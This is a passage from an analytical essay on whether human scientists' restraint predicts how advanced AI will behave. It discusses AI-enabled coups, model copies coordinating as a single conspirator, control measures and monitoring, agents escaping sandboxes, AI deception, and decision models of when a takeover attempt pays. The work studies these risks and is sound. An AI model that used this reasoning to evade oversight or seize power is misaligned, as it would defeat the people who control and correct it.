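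Olken also tried inviting more villagers to the meetings that held officials to account. This reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the cost. He suspects free riding, since villagers would notice when their own pay was short but could leave it to someone else to check the gravel.

Science relies mainly on the second kind of monitoring, by colleagues who have their own work to do. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys in which scientists answered questions about their own misconduct, and about 2% admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once. People may lie even in an anonymous survey, so the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity used a method called randomised response. In its simplest form, each person privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six whatever the truth, and answers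 honestly on any other number. No single "yes" proves anything, but the researchers can work backwards. If a share $\pi$ of people are guilty, the share who answer "yes" will be

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\pi.$$

Using methods of this kind, Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 4% of the 6,813 Dutch researchers who took part had fabricated data in the previous three years and about 4% had falsified it. About half said they often engaged in at least one lesser questionable practice, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the write-up. Researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect misconduct had lower odds of committing it (odds ratio 0.62). This fits the idea that monitoring deters misconduct, though honest researchers may just have more confidence in reviewers. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and the rest may behave differently.

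Some scientists break important rules when they think they can get away with it. Most don't, even though reviewers seldom see raw data, so fear of getting caught can't fully explain their honesty.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators concluded that he had forged an ethics approval. Several scientists abroad had known something of his plans and did not stop him, and his work became public when a journalist, Antonio Regalado, found the trial in a Chinese registry. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. The institutions punished him only after the children had been born. Punishment after the fact is enough to deter many imitators, but it would be useless against an act that nobody could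 recover from.

AI systems could be much easier to watch than He Jiankui was. A developer can record every word and action of a model and audit all of its work at little cost, whereas no university could read everything its biologists write. But somebody has to understand the records, and if a thousand copies each work many times faster than a person, most of the auditors will have to be AI systems too. An auditor built from the same model might share its faults. Watching closely for one kind of cheating can also lead to another, as happened in Indonesia, where more relatives of officials got jobs on village road projects that were going to be audited.

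### Death and succession

Most rulers lose office for reasons connected with how their country is doing, so it is hard to tell whether a change of ruler has any effect. In 2005, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from illness or accident, at times unrelated to the economy. Growth rates shifted after these deaths by more than chance would explain. The effect was strong under autocrats, but Jones and Olken found none in democracies.

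Courts, parliaments and elections limit what one person can do in a democracy, but an autocrat may face no limit except his own death. Mao Zedong held power until he died in 1976, and China began its market reforms about two years later. In a second study, in 2009, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that narrowly failed. They found that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed.

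Regimes usually survive the death of a dictator. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A party or ruling family can outlive its leader if enough people know how to hand over power.

Eminent scientists hold a kind of power, and they lose it when they die. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After these deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the field's leader while he was alive. Von Neumann's influence on American nuclear policy also ended with his death at 53.

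An AI model does not weaken with age, and anyone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run it again at any time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could let an institution preserve its goals for millions of years by storing them exactly and checking each new generation of AI against them. For now, though, developers replace AI models after much less time than a scientist's career lasts. Replacement limits a model as death limits a person, but only if the successor has different aims. A developer who used the old model to generate the new one's training data or grade its answers could pass on unwanted aims without noticing.

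### Why rulers need supporters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues base their theory of politics on the fact that every ruler, however brutal, depends on a "winning coalition", the group whose support is enough to keep him in office. He has to keep rewarding that group to stay in power. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

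Helpers can also refuse at the critical moment. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded the army and the security services. But members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days.

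Scientists depend at least as heavily on other people. To keep the atomic bomb for themselves, the physicists at Los Alamos would have had to win over the Army's guards, pilots, and workers at the uranium and plutonium plants. The project's workforce reached well over 100,000.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this protection. They describe three ways in which it might happen:

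- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally, and use them in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.
- Someone involved in building AI systems could give them secret loyalties, which would stay hidden while other people came to rely on them.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

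In each case people are seizing power with AI's help, so a perfectly obedient AI would make the problem worse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several bodies that can check one another to share access to the strongest systems. A military AI that refused an unlawful order would be doing what the members of Alpha did.

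The same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself, except that it needs fewer human accomplices. It still needs people to generate electricity, make chips and repair machines, so harming them would wreck its own supply of power and hardware. Capable robots would weaken that dependence, slowly or quickly.

### One mind in many copies

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described the powerful AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and millions could run at once, at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagined 50 million such geniuses suddenly appearing somewhere in the world and asked what a national security adviser should worry about. His list includes that the geniuses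 might have aims of their own and that someone might use them to seize power.

This country would be several times larger than the world's present community of researchers, but the difference in kind matters more than the difference in size. Human researchers work for rival universities, companies and governments, and a good many would enjoy proving one another wrong. A conspiracy among them would need people who disagree about almost everything to agree on one thing and keep it quiet. The geniuses could all be copies of one model. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with the same goals, if they can coordinate, are best treated as a single decision-maker. They may not even need to talk, because a copy can often work out what the others will do by asking what it would do itself. (This is the same lack of independence that weakens a million harmless runs as statistical evidence.)

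Copies of an AI model also have disadvantages as conspirators. A developer can put a model through a thousand staged temptations and wipe its memory after each one, which a detective can't do with a suspect, and what the developer learns about one copy will largely hold for the rest. Developers can also make conspiracy harder by using models from different companies to check one another's work, or by giving each copy only a narrow task and no way to contact the others. It is doubtful that they will, since running one best model everywhere is cheaper.

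Amodei's first essay also gives a good reason not to expect the geniuses to escape all limits at once. He argued that progress needs more than intelligence. Cells grow at their own speed, experiments need equipment, some data do not exist yet, and laws restrict what people can do. He expected intelligence to get around many of these limits, but over time. A country of geniuses without farms, factories or an army would at first be in a weak position to rule anyone.

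### Putting AI under institutions

Judges, auditors and employers are human inventions, and people can extend them to AI, though those who stress the difference between AI and human scientists tend to treat outer restraint as something AI lacks. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most thorough case for extending them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They say that people who fear superintelligence focus on a system's goals because they doubt anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead let capability grow while people keep the power.

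Many of their methods come from ordinary engineering. The rule of least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set threshold, important actions stay reversible, and simpler, more reliable systems monitor the more capable ones. They add that organisations hand over responsibility gradually. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

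That argument works well against a system that takes instructions too literally, but less well against one that behaves properly until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and one where defenders have an advantage because they can look inside the system. They also rely on companies to do the engineering, citing the self-driving car industry, where the cautious Waymo prospered while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. However, a crash is easy to trace to the car's maker, and they concede that social media companies escaped such discipline because the harm was hard to attribute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their insecure sandboxes even though everybody involved knew how sandboxes should work.

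In November 2026 the two returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announced a new research organisation. They call institutions an important source of stability but say that they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. They expect slow human and organisational change to limit the effects of AI more than any lack of capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test for it. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They see a widening gap between tasks where anyone can verify success, at which AI improves rapidly, and open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, AI will still depend on people to judge what counts as good research.

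### Trade and payment

Salib and Goldstein think that institutions of this kind will not be enough, because the AI would still be property under them. They model the conflict as a game in which humans and AI each choose either to ignore the other side or to attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000 each | humans 0, AI 5,000 |
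| **Humans attack** | humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 rather than 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000, though both could have had 3,000. This prisoner's dilemma depends on the assumption that striking first is a great advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would give a game with less incentive to attack.

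"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might sell people a cancer treatment in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In the paper's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, the total exceeds the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. As evidence, the paper cites a study of Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other, which found less religious violence there since. It also cites an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

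The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general only mean more trades, but if the AI is impatient enough, no number of trades will suffice. If the AI values each trade at $\gamma$ times the one before, all future trades together are worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5,000 only when $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. For daily trades this is not very demanding, since it means valuing next year at about 80% of this year. But an AI that expects to be replaced after two years would make only about 730 daily trades, worth 2,190 in all, and attacking would still look better. So trade provides safety only if the AI expects to last, and developers would have to give up some of their freedom to replace it.

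Even in the best case, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since each side will attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think the law serves partly as a signal that helps both sides settle on peace. They would refuse AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their affairs private, because each could upset the balance.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI should own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, with a right as inalienable as a person's right to her own body. One reason it gives for expecting AI systems to keep to the bargain is that they would want protection from each other. A serious drawback is that people would need an AI's consent to retrain it, even if it turned out to have bad aims.

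Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes a more modest bargain that requires no new law. Training may leave an AI with unintended wants that are easy to satisfy, such as a high score from whatever grades its work. If the developer always grants the high score unless it catches the AI undermining the developer's control, the AI has little to gain by rebelling. In the decision model, this raises $S$ almost to $G$. An AI that already gets 99% of what it wants, and is 90% sure that the developer will keep its word, should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%.

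Redwood Research compares an AI's modest wants to hunger. Almost anyone would steal to eat, and societies stay peaceful partly by making theft unnecessary. But if an AI also has ambitious aims that it hides, satisfying the modest ones could leave the ambitious ones to drive its behaviour. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of rewards for a small task, it generally denied having any hidden wants, and the money went to charity. The denial may be accurate, or the model may have been trained not to admit to such wants.

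### How powerful an AI these limits could hold

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claims to a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but not much more capable than people working with AI's help. They think anything beyond that is too uncertain to plan for, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. They predicted, for example, that AI would not greatly outdo trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, the case for human control weakens. They also set aside military AI, where Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see much of the danger.

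Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can control low-power systems without granting them anything, and a high-power system could easily defeat humanity, so rights would make no difference to it. Their proposal covers the wide range in between. They think that range could extend well past the point at which AI does every job better than people, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half the time. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay people to look after its servers and use its chips for something it values more.

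Salib and Goldstein's proposal works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, but they do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. Whether the proposal works therefore depends partly on physical supply, and two equally clever AI systems might treat people very differently because one had more electricity.

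Redwood Research expects payment to stop working once AI systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, because those systems could be almost certain of winning. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is also hopeful about cooperation and argues that both sides could gain more from it than from dominance. But it acknowledges that people could no longer enforce the terms once AI had surpassed them.

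Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect dependence on other people to stop limiting plotters before AI can defeat humanity. To replace the guards, officials and analysts whose refusal would stop a human plotter, an AI only has to do their jobs for someone who would rather not ask them.

Giving AIs rights could also bring an earlier end to the balance with humans that those rights are meant to preserve. An AI might trade peacefully for years, grow rich, buy the means to become far more powerful, and then no longer need people. Salib and Goldstein would let an AI keep its property and contracts only if it doesn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm humans. That condition restrains the AI only as long as losing its property would hurt it and someone is strong enough to take that property away.

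## Whether shared human values explain scientists' restraint

Outer restraint consists largely of other people, so it depends on their inner restraint. The 1991 Soviet coup failed partly because members of the Alpha unit refused an order. If nearly all humans inherit inner restraint, the good behaviour of human scientists is weak evidence about a mind that has not inherited it, however similar the two are as researchers.

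### A drive for approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, expects future AI to be ruthless, so he has to explain why people mostly aren't. He gives his answer in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025).

Byrnes treats the brain as a system that learns by reinforcement. It has a reward function, a rule that turns events into a score, and it learns to do more of whatever raised the score. He says pain lowers the score, eating when hungry raises it, and dozens of other things also affect it. He calls one of them Approval Reward. Suppose a chemist and her colleague Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased, the chemist's score rises, and if Zoe seems displeased, it falls. The effect then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Zoe is absent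 and the chemist only imagines what she would think.

So a chemist alone at midnight who is tempted to make up a missing measurement feels bad at once, even though Zoe will never find out. Byrnes thinks signals like this probably occur thousands of times a day in most people, and that they are the main source of pride and of the desires people are glad to have.

Developers usually reward AI differently. Byrnes asks what would happen if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want people to notice it following the rules, rather than to take pride in following them, and would look for chances to break them unseen. The person holding the button can reward only what they see, whereas Approval Reward depends on the chemist's own thoughts, including her thoughts about cheating in secret.

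Byrnes uses the same drive to explain long-term planning. An 18-year-old decides to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. Reinforcement learning usually handles delay with a factor $\gamma$, as Saklakov's model does. If a step is a day, a reward 15 years away keeps only

$$\gamma^{5475}$$

of its value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that is about $10^{-24}$, which would get nobody to a chemistry class. For the reward to keep even half its value, $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.99987. Byrnes thinks the discount rate is beside the point anyway, because the student has never become a doctor and has no such reward to learn from. Something must make the class attractive now, and he thinks it is almost always approval, real or imagined.

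If Byrnes is right, human ambition mostly follows routes that other people admire. A ten-year search for the cause of a disease brings approval at every stage, from the degree to the first grant to the prize. Secretly preparing to seize power brings none, so most people would never begin. Byrnes says people find plans without such approval so strange that they suspect a hidden motive even when the aim is good. When someone takes a highly paid job to give the money to charity, strangers tend to assume she really just wants the job.

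The desire for other people's approval would explain what limits a scientist who can plan and has resources. But how well it prevents harm depends on the values of the people whose approval she wants. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists presumably cared what other members of the cult thought of them, and the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos worked among colleagues who wanted the bomb to work.

Approval Reward would also make people easier to correct. An agent that wants only to cure cancer has a reason to resist changes to that goal, since it might then stop looking for the cure. People generally don't mind if their values change over the years, as long as they and the people they admire would approve of the change.

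### How much of this is neuroscience

Neuroscientists agree that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps to drive basic motives such as hunger, and that the brain learns from reward signals. There is also good evidence that approval acts as a reward. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned the brains of 19 people while they won money and while they read what strangers supposedly thought of their characters. Money and flattering descriptions both raised activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure that responds to rewards. Psychologists have also found that people pick up the rules around them, follow them and punish those who don't. According to *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the evidence suggests that they do so largely through fast, automatic processes.

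Byrnes hypothesizes that a small number of cell groups in the hypothalamus produce both compassion and the wish for approval, but nobody has yet identified those cells. He also hypothesizes that the wish for approval lies behind almost every long-term plan. That looks too strong, since the student may simply enjoy chemistry.

A reader objected that approval can't easily explain how people began to punish rule-breakers, because punishing a liar wins no admiration until everyone understands it as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that early punishment probably came from ordinary anger at people who got in the way, and that approval became the motive once others had learned to interpret the anger. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

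The argument about AI requires only that people inherit a strong concern for how others see them. This is a much weaker claim than the full hypothesis, and it is far better supported than the existence of any particular circuit.

### Psychology or incentives

Byrnes also thinks laws and institutions work tolerably well because something like 99% of people want to follow rules and to see others follow them. By contrast, designers of cryptocurrency systems assume that everyone is a potential thief, and he says their systems have done little of note outside their own networks.

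A simple model shows how much it could matter whether 99% of officials are honest. Suppose stolen public money has to get past three officials, each of whom would independently go along with the theft with probability $c$, so that all three go along with probability $c^3$. With the same three checks in place, that probability is one in a million if 1% of officials are corrupt and 97% if 99% are.

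In December 2024 Byrnes argued about this with Matthew Barnett in the comments under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which supported giving AI systems some legal rights. Barnett thought people seldom scheme because scheming seldom benefits them. When it does, he said, it spreads, as cheating with ChatGPT has among students, until schools change the rules. In his view, people inherit mostly simple physical preferences, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. They adopted property and contracts because these worked, and only later came to care about respecting them. He therefore expected AI systems facing similar problems to come to behave similarly.

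Byrnes answered that he never considers theft or murder, so his restraint doesn't come from calculating each day that they wouldn't benefit him. He suspected that anyone who studied how to get away with such crimes as seriously as people study economics would find opportunities. He described a man he regards as a sociopath. By Byrnes's account, the man lied constantly, took more than his share of the credit for a big paper, recruited students whose visas kept them from quitting, and went on to become head of research at a major American university. Byrnes agreed that culture supplies the rules, but said that people inherit the drive to care about whatever rules their group has.

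Experiments in which people can cheat without being caught support Byrnes on this point. In a common version, people roll a die in private, and the experimenter pays them according to the number they report. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) pooled 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants, who on average gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other institutions in 40 countries. Employees tried to contact the owner more often when the wallet held more money, the opposite of what people who cared only about profit would have done. They tried in 40% of cases when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the figure for that amount was 72%.

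Barnett is right that culture matters too. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz (2016) ran the die experiment with students in 23 countries and found more lying where corruption and tax evasion were more common. An inherited drive to follow local rules would explain this about as well as learned incentives would. The stakes in all these experiments were also tiny, and people who are honest about $94 might not be if they were offered control of a country.

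Whether incentives or shared values keep people honest matters most when an AI takeover would succeed. If incentives do, an AI could learn the same honesty but would have no reason to keep it once crime became safe. Byrnes gave the example of an AI that could double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed the people it did business with, but had a 40% chance of getting caught. AI systems don't fall ill, so some might take the risk. Barnett replied that people would retaliate while they were still strong, and that once they were weak an AI would have little reason to attack them, as modern people have little reason to attack hunter-gatherers. The second point is somewhat reassuring, but only if people own nothing that the AI needs.

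Another commenter, aogara, pointed out that companies and states at war already pursue their own interests with little conscience, and that institutions keep them mostly useful. Byrnes replied that companies have captured their regulators and aggressively marketed cigarettes and opioids. The people who run companies also breathe the same air as everyone else, which limits how much damage they will accept.

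### AI without the drive

Byrnes is not surprised that large language models behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, because they learn to predict human writing. He doesn't know whether much stronger models would still behave this way, and he stays out of that dispute because he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence.

Byrnes expects that to come from agents that learn by reinforcement or something similar, and he counts LeCun's planned systems among them. They would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that. Even a faithful copy might work differently in an AI that doesn't grow up with a human body in a human society. LeCun's guardrails, which include empathy and subservience, would have to supply the restraint instead.

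The last kind is the idealised agent of decision theory, which ranks outcomes and picks whichever action should lead to the best one. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't fit this framework under the usual assumptions. Such an agent wants to have a desire only because that desire helps bring about the outcome it prefers, so it has no separate wish to be the kind of agent that others admire.

This also affects the selection claim. LeCun and Ngo emphasise that evolution gave people drives to gain rank and power, which AI could do without. But if Byrnes is right, evolution also gave people their main inner restraint. In a reply to a reader, he suggests that the urge to dominate and the wish for approval come from different drives, and that some sociopaths have a strong urge to dominate but little wish for approval. An AI with neither drive would not enjoy ruling, but it would have no conscience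 to stop it taking control as a means to something else.

Byrnes expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be ruthless, and he explains why in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). He argues that if an AI can found companies or invent new fields of science, something must explain how it finds the rare actions that work. He knows of only two explanations that work in practice. Either the AI copies what skilled people do, or it relies on consequentialist planning.

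An AI that copies people picks up their decency along with their skill. An AI that plans, by contrast, is ruthless by default because it turns mild aims into extreme ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks that copying can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, and that developers who want superintelligence will therefore eventually have to rely on planning, whether they modify language models or replace them.

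One commenter objected that perfect imitators of humans would go far beyond their training data, since humans did so when they invented writing. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build new sciences. To make progress, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would pile up. He thinks that only planning towards outcomes could provide this, and that over the centuries such planning would erase whatever the models had learned from human text.

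AI systems built on language models now produce original research, which challenges part of this argument. Either copying goes further than Byrnes thought, or developers have already added a good deal of the outcome-driven learning that worries him. Byrnes attributes language models' abilities almost entirely to copying, but the same commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning is a growing share of their training. If that training explains their research ability, their restraint would depend on how much of their human character survives it.

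### Inheriting restraint from text

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who put the risk of disaster at about 5%, published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky in 2023. Yudkowsky often points out that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people don't care much about that goal and use contraception. Pope thinks this is a poor guide to AI training. Like Ngo, he notes that evolution worked only through the genome, whereas training directly changes what an AI has learned. He adds that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it.

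Pope adds that similar ways of learning from similar data produce similar minds, and that AI systems will learn mostly from human writing. Developers can also more easily train a system to pursue a goal when they have many examples of people pursuing it. Human writing contains many examples of people helping each other and keeping their word. It also contains plenty of betrayal, along with a great deal of disapproval of it.

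The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing shortly before he joined Anthropic, similarly notes that language models learn early what people mean by honesty and harmlessness. A model could understand these concepts without caring about them, but he thinks learning them early makes it more likely that training will build the model's motives around them.

Carlsmith's more original claim is that a safe AI's motives don't have to be very human. He grants that if an AI reshapes the world to fit its values as closely as possible, even a small flaw in those values could be disastrous. But he argues that this doesn't hold for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He compares a program that recognises pictures of cats with one that has to produce the most catlike image possible. The first can classify nearly every picture correctly even if its concept of a cat is odd, because nothing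 pushes that concept to an extreme. Similarly, he imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which is slightly different from honesty. It may still refuse to lie in every situation it faces, just as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy.

Carlsmith lists inhibition, an aversion to certain actions in themselves, among the things that decide whether an AI goes rogue. It can be added to the earlier calculation of when an attempted takeover pays. If $I$ is the cost to the agent of acting against its own scruples, the chance of success it needs becomes

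$$p^* = \frac{S + L + I}{G + L}.$$

In the earlier example, with $S = 100$, $G = 1{,}000$ and $L = 100$, the human scientist needed an 18% chance of success for a bid to be worthwhile. Scruples worth 900 raise that to 100%, so even a bid certain to succeed would leave her no better off than carrying on with her career. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon and can't go to prison had $S = 10$, $G = 10{,}000$ and $L = 0$. The same scruples raise its threshold only from 0.1% to about 9%. An AI with more to gain needs a stronger conscience than a person, and Carlsmith worries about getting the strength right, because ambition outweighs a conscience that is too weak and one that is too strong makes the AI too cautious to be useful.

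He also worries that an AI with long-term goals will find a way to pursue them that its scruples don't rule out, such as taking control without lying. He expects people to want at least some AIs that pursue goals over years. Although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, he still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs to turn down power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

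### Curiosity without the feeling

Many scientists would say that curiosity drives them, and curiosity seems a safe motive because it can be satisfied without gaining power over anyone. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) found that people's curiosity about trivia questions correlated with activity in part of the striatum, and that people would spend scarce tokens or wait longer to see the answers. A scientist with this motive gets some of her reward from the work itself. Still, curiosity kept several of Rotblat's colleagues at work on the atomic bomb, so it protects against personal ambition better than it protects against scientists building something dangerous.

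Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable AI would not need to feel curious. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book, separates the feeling from its function, which is to get people to investigate things that may turn out to matter. A mind can do the same by estimating the value of information. If an odd patch of soil has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding something worth 5,000, and digging costs 2, the expected gain is $5 - 2 = 3$, so digging is worthwhile without any feeling of curiosity. A mind that noticed how often odd discoveries later proved useful could set aside time for them as a policy. The formula given earlier for choosing experiments is a small example of this reasoning.

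Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a mind without curiosity would choose to add it. They compare adding it to taking a pill that makes people delighted whenever they open a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but few people would want the pill, and it might distract them from driving anywhere. They make a similar argument about boredom, honour and friendship, saying that an AI that cares about none of these can find another way to get whatever practical benefits they bring.

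This is a strong reply to the view that intelligence brings human feelings with it. It is weaker against Pope and Carlsmith, who think AI may pick up human motives because it learns from people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models might come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans do.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that giving an AI some human values wouldn't help much. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% good, and it may act very differently once it has far more options. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might make people relive the same best day forever. One that wanted to preserve humanity might first edit people to suit its taste, much as people might rid nature of mosquitoes that kill children. These examples involve an AI that already controls the world, so they don't refute Carlsmith's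 hope that imperfect motives could still be good enough to make an AI refuse that control.

### People without an ordinary conscience

Psychopathy offers a partial test of whether shared values explain scientists' restraint, because callous people grow up among the same rules and stories as everyone else. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's 20-item checklist, and in North America they generally count a score of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined surveys of the general population and estimated that about 1.2% of adults meet the checklist's standard.

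Psychopathic people usually know the moral rules. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands caressing or hurting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other men's, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films were feeling. Their ability to empathize seems largely intact, but they don't use it unprompted. Carlsmith accepts that an AI could likewise understand honesty without caring about it.

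An experiment by Frank Schmauk (1970) bears on the dispute between Byrnes and Barnett. He had prisoners and other men learn to avoid mistakes that led to an electric shock, a loss of money or a spoken rebuke. Psychopathic prisoners learned poorly when the penalty was a shock or a rebuke, but about as well as the others when it was a loss of money. Incentives can therefore work on people who don't mind disapproval, if someone finds the right incentives and is there to apply them.

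Psychopathic people behave much worse than others when supervision ends. James Hemphill, Robert Hare and Stephen Wong (1998) reviewed studies of released prisoners and found that within a year psychopathic ones were about three times as likely as the rest to reoffend, and about four times as likely to do so violently. Stephen Porter and colleagues (2009) examined the records of 310 Canadian offenders and found that the psychopathic ones had been about two and a half times as likely to get early release. They had apparently persuaded their assessors, which is a reason to doubt any test of an AI's character that relies on what the AI says.

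Paul Babiak, Craig Neumann and Robert Hare (2010) studied 203 managers and executives chosen for company development programmes. About 4% scored 30 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the usual cutoff for psychopathy. High scorers got better ratings for communication and strategic thinking but worse ones for teamwork and performance. Psychopathy therefore doesn't keep people out of positions of influence, though this was a selected group at a few companies.

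These studies can overstate or understate the danger of lacking a conscience. Prison samples contain people who got caught, and many psychopathic people are impulsive and easily bored, which leads to crime regardless of how they feel about others. The same traits make them bad at long, patient plans. A capable AI without a conscience may not have that weakness, so the modest achievements of most psychopaths are not very reassuring. But a lack of conscience doesn't create ambition. Byrnes says the other high-functioning sociopath he has known was not particularly interested in power.

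Studies of children suggest that both inheritance and upbringing contribute to callousness. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) compared more than 3,600 pairs of identical and fraternal twins aged seven, and concluded that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest. Growing up in the same home explained almost none of it. These findings are hard to reconcile with Barnett's view that people inherit little more than physical preferences. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adopted children and found more early callousness in those whose biological mothers had a history of serious antisocial behaviour, although the mothers had little or no contact with them. But the link was weaker when the adoptive mother gave the child plenty of praise and encouragement.

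## What AI systems that do research have shown so far

When LeCun first pointed to Einstein, there were no AI scientists to compare him with. In 2026 AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and no takeover followed. Defenders of the default claim can now cite how such systems behave as well as how they resemble people. The strength of this evidence depends on whether there was good reason to expect trouble at this level of ability, and on whether the systems had anything to gain by causing it.

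### The discoveries of 2026

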